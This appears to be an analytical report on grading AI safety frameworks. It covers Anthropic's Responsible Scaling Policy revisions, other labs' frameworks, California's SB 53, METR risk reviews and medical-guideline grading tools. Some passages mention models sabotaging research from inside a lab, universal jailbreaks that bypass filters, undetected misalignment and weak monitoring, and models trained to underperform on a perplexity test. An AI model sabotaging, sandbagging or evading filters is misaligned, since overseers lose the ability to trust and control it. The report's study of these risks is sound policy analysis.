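| EU Code, March 2025: discrimination becomes optional | Clearer and easier | Weaker |
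| EU Code, final: developers must also look for risks to rights | Less clear and harder | Stronger than the March draft |
| EU Code, final: exception if no evaluator is available | Easier | Weaker if developers misuse it |
| NIST: detailed advice on evaluations | Clearer | Probably stronger |
| NIST: more emphasis on marginal risk | Easier for models similar to existing ones | Could be weaker |

Judging models by marginal risk sensibly directs effort towards those that would make things worse. But each new model raises the baseline for the next. If every developer compares its model with its rivals' latest releases, small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any developer having to act.

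These examples don't suggest that developers' comments always weaken guidance. NIST's advice on evaluations made the guidance clearer and probably more protective. The EU drafters kept outside evaluation despite the companies' objections, and they restored part of what the March draft had taken out in response to civil society's comments. The comments are also public or widely reported, so outsiders can see which group asked for a change.

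### Who judges the newest AI commitments

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plans to develop best practice together with developers. This gives developers an early say over what is workable. It could also produce better guidance, because developers know how their systems are built. Unlike most standards bodies, the institute has staff who can test whether a recommended safeguard stops them from misusing a model. It would help if the institute published those results separately from developers' views on what is feasible.

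The White House and leading developers agreed commitments in September 2026. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes them as voluntary and a step towards self-regulation. The White House's AI task force and the developers then agreed deadlines for four of them. According to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse), companies should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

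The companies helped to set these deadlines, so they have already had a say in what is workable. Outside evaluators could judge whether the controls work if they get enough access to test models and safeguards. A compliance committee checks only whether a company follows the controls, which may be too weak even if the company complies fully. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline, whereas California's SB 53 at least provides for fines.

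The Dumfries House Principles are much broader. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the companies that agreed to them in December 2026, after a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the ten principles. Developers promise, for example, to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding, and mentions no one whose job is to judge whether they are workable or effective. They would score badly for clarity, but few developers would find them hard to accept, because each company can decide what "safe" means.

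Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Such a body would test models, which is closer to judging effect than anything in the Dumfries House Principles. But if the developers run it, they could decide which tests are practical and what result counts as a pass.

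Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing cannot by itself change companies' behaviour. Companies would also have to fix the faults that testers find, and someone would have to be clearly responsible for each step, or the tests could become a "checkbox exercise". The Southwest case supports this. The FAA knew about the missed checks within a day of Southwest discovering them, but the planes kept flying because nobody made the airline stop.

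Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies test one another's models before release. A rival would have the expertise to find faults and a strong motive to look for them, which a developer testing its own model may not have. But each company would know that its rivals would soon test its own models, so they might all agree on an easy test.

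## Have AI labs weakened commitments that proved hard to keep?

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so they can change a commitment they find too hard to keep. Some changes remove a demand that nobody could meet, some make a commitment clearer, and some reduce protection. One revision can do several of these.

Anthropic's record is the easiest to check. The company published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. It keeps the old versions online and gives reasons for most of the changes.

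### Anthropic's early revisions

A year into the policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four lapses, which it describes on its page of policy updates (2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tests named in the policy, although the policy arguably required an update first. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, and Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin the policy required.

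Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It decided it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance, and it changed the policy in response to three of the four lapses. The table lists the main changes up to May 2025, based on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Earlier commitment | Revision | Anthropic's reason | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
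| Test models fully every three months | Every six months (October 2024) | Frequent tests left too little time to improve them | Unclear |
| Leave a sixfold margin of scale below each danger threshold | Estimate informally how further scaling would change the results (October 2024) | The science could not support an exact margin | Removes an impossible demand |
| Apply stricter safeguards to a model that can copy itself and adapt | Run more tests and speed up preparations (October 2024) | A model at that level would not need the stricter safeguards | Less protection if Anthropic is wrong |
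| Use a detailed list of safeguards at the next safety level | Meet a general standard (October 2024) | Risks and safeguards change | Less clear; protection depends on who judges it |
| Define tests for each safety level one level ahead | Reconsider every threshold after each upgrade of safeguards (March 2025) | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Less protection if the tests come too late |
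| Protect model weights from insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Exclude all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state (May 2025) | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | Less protection |

The safety margin was meant to leave room for a model to improve between tests. But Anthropic couldn't predict how much more capable a model would become with scale, so any exact margin would have been a guess. Dropping it probably reduced protection only slightly, though outsiders will find an informal estimate harder to check.

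The change to the testing interval is harder to judge. A few days' leeway would have fixed the lapse, but Anthropic doubled the interval because it thought rushing made the tests worse. Good tests twice a year could catch more than poor ones four times a year, but a dangerous model could also go undetected for longer.

Anthropic also dropped a promise it could have kept. In 2023 it had said it would manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, found no such promise in the other four frameworks they reviewed, and called Anthropic's decision to drop it concerning. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers mostly expect superintelligent AI to end in disaster. Their point doesn't depend on that view, because a company that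 can't afford to pause probably won't, and keeping enough money in reserve is a clear and feasible step.

### Insiders and stolen weights

The May 2025 change affected AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards. They include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security measures against theft of a model's weights. Anthropic first put ASL-3 into use that same month, so it narrowed the standard just before having to meet it.

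Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons comes from many people using a model without filters. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets around the filters, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated AI research, the other danger that triggered ASL-3, Anthropic worried mainly about models sabotaging its work from inside the company, which doesn't require theft either.

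This reasoning is weaker if a thief publishes the weights, because one employee could then give everyone an unfiltered copy that Anthropic could not withdraw. Anthropic can often fix a jailbreak. Theft might still be much less likely than a jailbreak, but Anthropic gave no estimate of either. We also can't tell whether Anthropic changed its mind about the danger or found that it couldn't meet the standard in time.

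### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic made the biggest revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. It had previously described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version removes this language.

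Anthropic's old promise already had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the promise was unconditional, and Anthropic did not correct them.

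Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards are inadequate, with an exception for rivals' conduct | Promise to delay highly capable models only if Anthropic has a clear lead or every close rival has strong safeguards |
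| Theft of weights by states | Stronger security for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Make a case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Pursue published safety goals once a model can double the pace of AI progress |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever rivals do |

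The new promises to delay are easy to keep because they may rarely, if ever, apply. They apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will do so can make a good case for safety. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds.

Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds. For example, models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that doesn't prove they could help someone make a weapon, and laboratory trials take so long that newer models appear before the trials finish. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

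To support the last reason, Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". That remark is about RAND's Security Level 5, but the standard Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations is the less demanding Level 4. Level 4 may be too expensive for a company whose rivals don't pay for it, but RAND's remark doesn't show that Level 4 is impossible.

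Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it kept the demanding standards in writing and stopped promising to meet them on its own. That is more honest than calling a weak safeguard strong, but it leaves less protection than the old promise would have if Anthropic had kept it.

### A threshold that was about to matter

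Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research at a convenient time. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but added that that possibility was becoming harder to rule out and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one.

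Anthropic had already begun writing a sabotage risk report for each new leading model, so it was still examining the danger. But at the lower threshold, it no longer promises to make a case that the risks are acceptable. It now recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety at the higher threshold.

Anthropic revised the remaining threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is crossed only if AI progress speeds up overall. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but other causes slowed it by the same amount, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. This makes the definition clearer and the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic argues that steady progress would not be the runaway acceleration it wants to detect. Critics could reply that a company whose research depends so heavily on AI already needs stronger safeguards against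 sabotage.

### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Critics such as Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, focus on trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many of its earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

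Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy, at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

The value of Anthropic's promise to pause depends heavily on how likely Anthropic was to keep it. Suppose that a pause would remove 40% of the risk, and that the risk reports Anthropic introduced in the same revision would remove 5% if done properly, with a 90% chance of that happening. The reports would then remove 4.5% of the risk in expectation, and the promise would remove more than that only if the chance of Anthropic keeping it was above about 11%.

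However, Anthropic could have introduced the reports and kept the promise. Its best reason for dropping the promise is that it discouraged honesty. Once a model passed a threshold, Anthropic had to add expensive safeguards or stop, so it had a reason to decide that the model hadn't passed. Without the promise, it can admit that the risk is high, but it can also carry on anyway. Williams and Freund expect a report that does this to attract far less attention than a broken promise to pause.

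Developers can still slow down without having promised to. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents, so competition doesn't make every delay impossible. But each company chose when to slow down and for how long, and outsiders had no commitment to hold it to.

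### Commitments that became stronger

The February revision also added several commitments. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund note that no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, and by April it had met two useful ones. It had finished an internal report on data retention and launched research projects on much stronger security, though starting such projects is easier than securing a model.

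Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. The promise spreads good practice, but it doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic more than they cost the rival.

Later revisions gave outsiders more power. In April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's board, gained the right to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose in general terms when it removes information from a public report. But the same revision requires Anthropic to share the full report with only 200 or more staff, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic said it was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

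Anthropic has also given outsiders more access than its policy required. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that since October, six people from METR have been able to use Anthropic's internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team can. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Even so, the public sees little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, although that is better than relying only on Anthropic's.

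### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Other companies have changed their frameworks too. xAI's final framework, for example, omits thresholds that were in its February 2025 draft. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards unless it publishes a list of changes and the reasons for them.

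OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025. It reduced the four risk levels to two, High and Critical, which made the text clearer and probably did little to weaken protection, because it removed only the lowest levels. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and said it would address the risk through its usage policies and its rules for how models behave. That may be enough for everyday political manipulation, but a usage policy has no threshold at which OpenAI must hold back a model, so the change reduced protection against a dangerously persuasive model.

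The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than those for Anthropic's 2024 exception, though OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

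Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the safeguards described there might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that some safeguards do little for society if only one company has them. If one developer protects its weights from theft but another with an equally dangerous model does not, a thief can steal the second model. That September, the company strengthened the framework by adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. It also began to require safety reviews before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

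All three companies have therefore made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time. OpenAI's rule offers some protection because it requires the company to stay above its least careful rival, but the company could still fall well below its original standard.

### How fines could reward modest promises

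California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives companies a new reason to promise less, because they can face fines of up to $1 million each time they break their own framework.

Suppose a developer plans ten releases a year and expects to miss a promised outside test for one of them. If it promises to test every model, it risks a fine of up to $1 million a year, even though it runs the other nine tests. A developer that promises only to "consider" testing can skip all ten without risking a fine.

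A $1 million fine alone probably wouldn't change the largest developers' behaviour much, because it is trivial compared with the cost of delaying a major product. A public finding that a company broke the law could be more damaging. A developer's lawyers may choose cautious wording to avoid both.

Anthropic's response partly fits this prediction. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker alternative like this, and that the framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both the framework and version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling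 Policy as necessary for flexibility.

Anthropic gives a more innocent explanation, which is that it wants to keep its main policy focused on the worst risks and deal with legal requirements separately. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk using specific thresholds, while Anthropic uses the term in its ordinary sense. Comparing the two documents line by line could show which explanation is better. Anthropic's account is probably right if they differ mainly in definitions and scope, but fear of penalties is more likely if firm promises in the voluntary policy become options in the legal one.

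SB 53 probably didn't cause the end of the promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the effort began before the law passed. Frameworks in general also haven't shrunk since it passed, as the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index showed.

SB 53 could also make it harder for developers to weaken a framework quietly. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. This partly addresses Stelling and colleagues' complaint about unexplained changes, although a developer can still give a weak justification.

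California can influence how much companies promise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a law that trusts developers to design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. The report says California still has to decide how detailed developers' frameworks must be. Requiring specific thresholds and tests would keep companies from avoiding fines just by being vague, but requiring too much detail could lock in methods that soon become outdated, as some of Anthropic's early tests did.

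The Carnegie report also presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for future laws. A modest but accurate framework can provide better evidence than an ambitious one that nobody follows. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so a poor choice in California could affect other states.

### Kept promises and low risk

A developer could keep every promise in its framework and still be dangerous if the framework leaves out an important risk. Collman and colleagues criticise developers for listing the dangers they can foresee without estimating the total risk. They want frameworks to estimate how likely a company is to overlook a dangerous ability, fail to detect it, or lack a safeguard for it, and how much risk would remain with every available safeguard in place.

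Collman and colleagues give Anthropic's treatment of highly persuasive models as an example. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it did not understand this ability well enough to include it in its commitments. Anthropic also said it would make a compelling case that it had not left out any threat with a substantial amount of risk. Collman and colleagues argue that not understanding a danger is no evidence that it is small. They want companies to publish numerical estimates, even rough ones, and update them.

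Collman and colleagues argue that even if a company invented a reassuring number, others could at least challenge it. Their review covers frameworks from 2023 to early 2025, before Anthropic began publishing overall risk assessments. Those assessments address part of the criticism, though they mostly use terms such as "low" and "very low" rather than numbers.

METR has reviewed several of these assessments. The table shows how its conclusions compare with Anthropic's.

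| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Risk of sabotage by models was very low | Agreed, partly because the models had limited capabilities |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Risk of catastrophe was very low | Anthropic had not adequately supported this |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Risk was low | Probably right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities |
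| Automated research, November 2026 | Risk was low | Agreed, but the models might have passed an early-warning threshold |

The October 2026 review is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that the company's models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Jurkovic and colleagues gave most of the credit to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or training that makes models better behaved.

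If risk is low because models cannot yet cause a disaster, it could rise as they improve, even if Anthropic keeps all its promises. A year without a catastrophe would then be weak evidence that the safeguards work. Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

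METR's review also has limits. It was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication.

METR had more access for its November review of automated research. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

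A clear threshold can be misleading when the measurement is uncertain. An estimate of 1.97 is below two, but if it could easily be off by 10%, the true value might be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2. Anthropic could make the threshold more useful by requiring extra safeguards once the plausible range reaches two, rather than once the central estimate does.

A lab can keep a commitment in its policy while the safeguard itself has gaps. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy kept the commitment to filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a summary by a security blogger, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months, and it then rated the risk from known kinds of these weapons less favourably. Comparing versions of the policy would not have revealed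 that gap.

### A limit based on predicting text

A limit on model capabilities that applied to every developer could solve the problem of one developer pausing alone. AI labs could agree on the limit and raise it in stages. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each stage.

One possible measure of capability is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each word before seeing it. For a passage of N words, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next:

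perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If a model gives three successive words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. That means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model gives the right words higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity. In practice, models predict pieces of words, so a fair comparison has to adjust for how each model divides up the text.

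Calculating perplexity takes little compute and gives an exact number, so using it would avoid many arguments about whether a model has passed a threshold. Perplexity also tends to fall as developers train larger models on more text. A limit on perplexity would therefore be far more actionable than a rule that models must not become "dangerously capable".

However, a model's capabilities depend only partly on how well it predicts text. A limit on perplexity could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded for success.

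Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer that reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its model's most dangerous skills. Developers who cheat on tests usually want a model to look stronger, but under this limit they would want it to look weaker. They could train it to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other abilities intact.

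The labs could test whether perplexity misses dangerous skills by comparing models with similar perplexity but different amounts of reinforcement learning. If the models with more reinforcement learning were much better at cyberattacks or at automating AI research, a limit on perplexity alone would allow dangerous models. The labs would then need to test for those abilities directly, and they would again have difficulty deciding when a model has passed a threshold.

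## How can a grader count both ease and effect?

A limit on perplexity would be easy to apply but might not stop dangerous models, while a ban on "dangerously capable" models would target them more directly but be harder to apply. To compare such proposals, a grader has to combine a score for ease with a score for effect, and the formula used can change which proposal ranks higher.

The table shows invented grades for two AI safety frameworks on the seven criteria of the GovAI rubric. An A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0.

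| Category | Criterion | Framework X | Framework Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | 1 | 4 |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | 1 | 4 |
| Adherence | Feasibility | 5 | 2 |
| Adherence | Compliance | 4 | 3 |
| Adherence | Empowerment | 4 | 3 |
| Assurance | Transparency | 5 | 3 |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | 3 | 3 |

The company that wrote X would almost certainly do what it promises, but this would barely reduce risk. Y contains much stronger safeguards, though its company might fail to deliver some of them. The next table applies five scoring rules to these grades. Each category's score is the average of its criteria.

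| Scoring rule | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven criteria | 3.29 | 3.14 | X |
| Average of the three categories | 3.11 | 3.22 | Y |
| Minimum of 3 for effectiveness | Fails | Passes | Y |
| Effectiveness × adherence | 4.3 | 10.7 | Y |
| Effectiveness × adherence × assurance | 17.3 | 32.0 | Y |

### What each rule gets wrong

The plain average lets ease make up for a lack of protection. X is three grades better than Y on feasibility, which cancels out being three grades worse on credibility. If the grader averages the categories instead, Y overtakes X, because effectiveness then counts for a third of the total rather than two sevenths. Neither ranking means much, because both leads are less than a sixth of a grade.

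A minimum score for effectiveness rules out X, however well it scores on other criteria. But it ignores feasibility, so a framework that nobody could carry out might pass. Adding a minimum feasibility score of 3 would prevent that but would also reject Y, which doesn't help a grader who has to choose between X and Y. Companies already above the minimum also have no reason to improve.

Small grading errors can change whether a framework passes when the grade it deserves is near the minimum. Suppose graders' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one grade. A framework that deserves 3.5 would then fail about 31% of the time, and one that deserves 2.5 would pass just as often. Averaging four graders' scores would reduce both figures to about 16%, but only if their errors are independent.

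Multiplying effectiveness by adherence resembles multiplying a measure's effect by the probability that developers adopt it. However, letter grades aren't probabilities, so the result depends on how many points an F is worth. If an F is worth 0 and an A is worth 5, a framework with 1 for effectiveness and 5 for adherence scores 5 and ranks below one with 2 and 3, which scores 6. If each grade were worth one point more, both would score 12.

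An average within a category can also hide a fatal weakness. A framework with an F for feasibility and an A for both compliance and empowerment would get 3.3 for adherence, even though staff couldn't do what it promises, however well supervised they were. A grader could avoid this by using the lowest of the three adherence grades. X would then score 4 and Y would score 8.

Alaga and colleagues suggest a formula that gives each of the three categories a weight and multiplies them all together. But in a product, the weights change every framework's total by the same factor, so they can't affect the ranking. A grader who wants effectiveness to count for more could square the effectiveness score.

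Effectiveness scores are also the least certain. Graders can judge clarity by reading the text, and feasibility partly by finding out whether anyone has done it before. But nobody has a record of which frameworks prevented catastrophes. If the graders scored X's effectiveness one grade too low and Y's one grade too high, the corrected products would be 8.7 for X and 8.0 for Y, putting X ahead.

Uncertainty about effectiveness is a reason to publish a range for it rather than leave it out. A grader who leaves it out ranks frameworks as if they all protected people equally well. With a margin of one grade either way, X's effectiveness is between 0 and 2 and Y's is between 3 and 5. Even at 2, X falls below the minimum of 3, so a grader can reject it without knowing its exact score.

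### Three tools for medical guidelines

Medical researchers have graded guidance for decades, with different tools for different questions. AGREE II, the most widely used, is mainly for judging how a group of experts produced and presented a guideline. AGREE-REX is for judging the recommendations themselves. GLIA, the GuideLine Implementability Appraisal, is for finding obstacles to carrying them out.

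| Tool | What graders look at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AGREE II | 23 items in six areas, including rigour, clarity and conflicts of interest | Six separate scores and two overall judgements |
| AGREE-REX | Nine items, including the evidence, its relevance to patients, and the values behind the advice | A score for each item and a judgement on whether to use the guideline |
| GLIA | 31 items, most of them applied to each recommendation separately | A list of obstacles and possible remedies |

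In *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)*, Shiffman, Dixon and colleagues (2005) explain that they tried and dropped a simple numerical score because the items weren't equally important. Graders instead answer each item "yes", "no", "don't know" or "not applicable", and each "no" goes on a list of obstacles. The most important items ask whether a recommendation makes clear what to do and when to do it.

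The team tried GLIA on a draft guideline about fluid behind the eardrum in children. The draft told doctors to record certain findings at the "initial assessment", but doctors might disagree about which visit that was, so the final version said "at each assessment". The team also found that many doctors would need new equipment and skills for the recommended hearing tests. The professional societies considered that obstacle when they planned how to introduce the guideline.

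GLIA also has an item on whether a recommendation appears valid, and the results can differ from those on clarity. *Improving the adaptability of WHO evidence-informed guidelines for nutrition actions* describes an assessment of eight recommendations with an electronic version of the tool. One recommendation passed on clarity about both what to do and when to do it but failed on validity. Another had the opposite results, so a single total score could have made the two look alike.

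AGREE-REX separates ease from effect less clearly. Brouwers, Spithoff and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Validation of a Tool*, define a good recommendation as one that is credible and possible to implement. They had 322 people try a draft of the tool on 161 guidelines. The overall score correlated at 0.81 with how implementable the raters found the advice and at 0.76 with how credible they found it. The same people gave all these ratings, so a good general impression may have raised them all.

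### Whether good AGREE scores mean good advice

A guideline's AGREE II scores are weak predictors of its AGREE-REX score. Brouwers and colleagues found that the overall AGREE-REX score correlated at only 0.10 with AGREE II's clarity score and 0.27 with its rigour score. The highest correlation was 0.43, with the applicability score, which covers things such as costs and advice on putting the guideline into practice.

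One reason for the low figure for clarity may be that nearly all the guidelines were clear, and a quality that hardly varies can't do much to separate good guidelines from bad ones. In *Assessment of the quality of recommendations from 161 clinical practice guidelines* (Florez, Brouwers and colleagues, 2020), the same guidelines averaged 81% for clarity, 57% for rigour and 37% for applicability. *Quality of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control in Type 2 Diabetes* also found consistently good scores for clarity, and suggests that clarity may be easier to achieve or that the organisations writing guidelines may value it more.

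Graders still give clarity a good deal of credit. The AGREE II instructions set no weights for the six scores and rule out calculating the overall rating from them. Hoffmann-Eßer, Siering and colleagues (2017), in *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II*, used ratings of 719 guidelines to work out the weights that graders applied in practice. Ten more points for rigour went with three more for overall quality, and ten more for clarity went with two more. The other four areas had less influence. In 10 of the 70 publications that reported an overall rating, the researchers had apparently just averaged the six scores, as Alaga and colleagues expect readers of their own rubric to do.

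A more direct test is to have other experts judge the advice. Nuckols, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Rigorous Development does not Ensure that Guidelines are Acceptable*, did this when California was choosing a guideline for treating injured workers. They used the original version of AGREE to grade five guidelines, which scored 81% to 88% for rigour and 88% to 100% for clarity. A separate panel of 11 clinicians then judged whether the advice on up to 16 topics agreed with their own understanding of the evidence. The panel found the advice valid on only 6% to 50% of the topics each guideline covered, and the guideline with the lowest percentage had scored 100% for clarity.

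But the panel did not review the research, so its members may have been wrong. They included surgeons and chiropractors, who were judging limits on their own work, and the panel was generally uncomfortable with the more restrictive guidelines. Its ratings could partly reflect the interests of practitioners the guidelines would restrict. All five guidelines had also passed a quality check before the study began, so the study can't show how the panel would have rated badly made ones.

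Watine and Bunting (2008), in *Mass colorectal cancer screening*, compared 12 guidelines with systematic reviews of the evidence and found no relation between AGREE quality and validity, but they judged all 12 equally valid, so they couldn't have found one. Nine of the guidelines recommended screening and three didn't, mostly because of its cost or its fit with local services. Experts can therefore agree about an effect and still give different advice.

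Tools like AGREE can also give credit for citing weak evidence. *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?* (McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues, 2007) examined 338 recommendations on preventing heart disease. Of these, 231 cited randomised trials, but only 105 rested on high-quality evidence.

This evidence doesn't prove that AGREE II scores are unrelated to sound advice, because researchers have no agreed standard for a good recommendation and most of these studies are small or cover only fairly good guidelines. But a high score is not enough to show that a guideline's advice is sound, and AI graders should likewise not assume that a well-presented safety framework gives sound advice.

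### Grading by strength in Virginia

If graders score strength separately, people may write stronger recommendations. In September 2018, a non-profit group of seven hospitals based in Roanoke, Virginia, redesigned its reviews of serious incidents. Specialists in human factors, who study how to fit work to people's abilities, joined the reviews and pushed for stronger actions. The hospitals also trained their safety staff, gave each person a defined role, and told senior leaders about incidents early so the leaders could help with money and time.

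Wolf, Gorman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Root Cause Analysis and Action*, give an example of the actions that followed one ventilator incident. Educating staff was a weak action, removing two of the machine's three batteries was intermediate, and fixing the ventilator permanently to the wall was strong.

The researchers compared incidents before and after the change. Four raters used the action hierarchy to grade every action, without being told which period it came from, and then met to settle their disagreements.

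| | Before (January 2016 to September 2018) | After (September 2018 to February 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 44 | 13 |
| Actions | 230 | 79 |
| Incidents with at least one strong action | 19 (43%) | 9 (69%) |
| Incidents with two or more strong actions | 3 (7%) | 7 (54%) |

The rise from 43% to 69% could be due to chance, since Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.12. The rise in incidents with at least two strong actions is much harder to explain by chance, since the same test gives a p-value of about 0.001. Reviews after the change produced slightly more actions per incident (6.1, up from 5.2), which gave them more chances to include a strong one, but the difference is too small to explain the whole increase.

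The study had no comparison group, and the hospitals changed many things at once, so the result can't be credited to grading alone. Three of the four raters were human factors experts, the profession whose contribution the study assessed. Wolf and colleagues confirmed that the hospitals had carried out every strong action, but didn't measure the effect of each one. They report no further errors under similar conditions, but the follow-up was short and such errors are rare.

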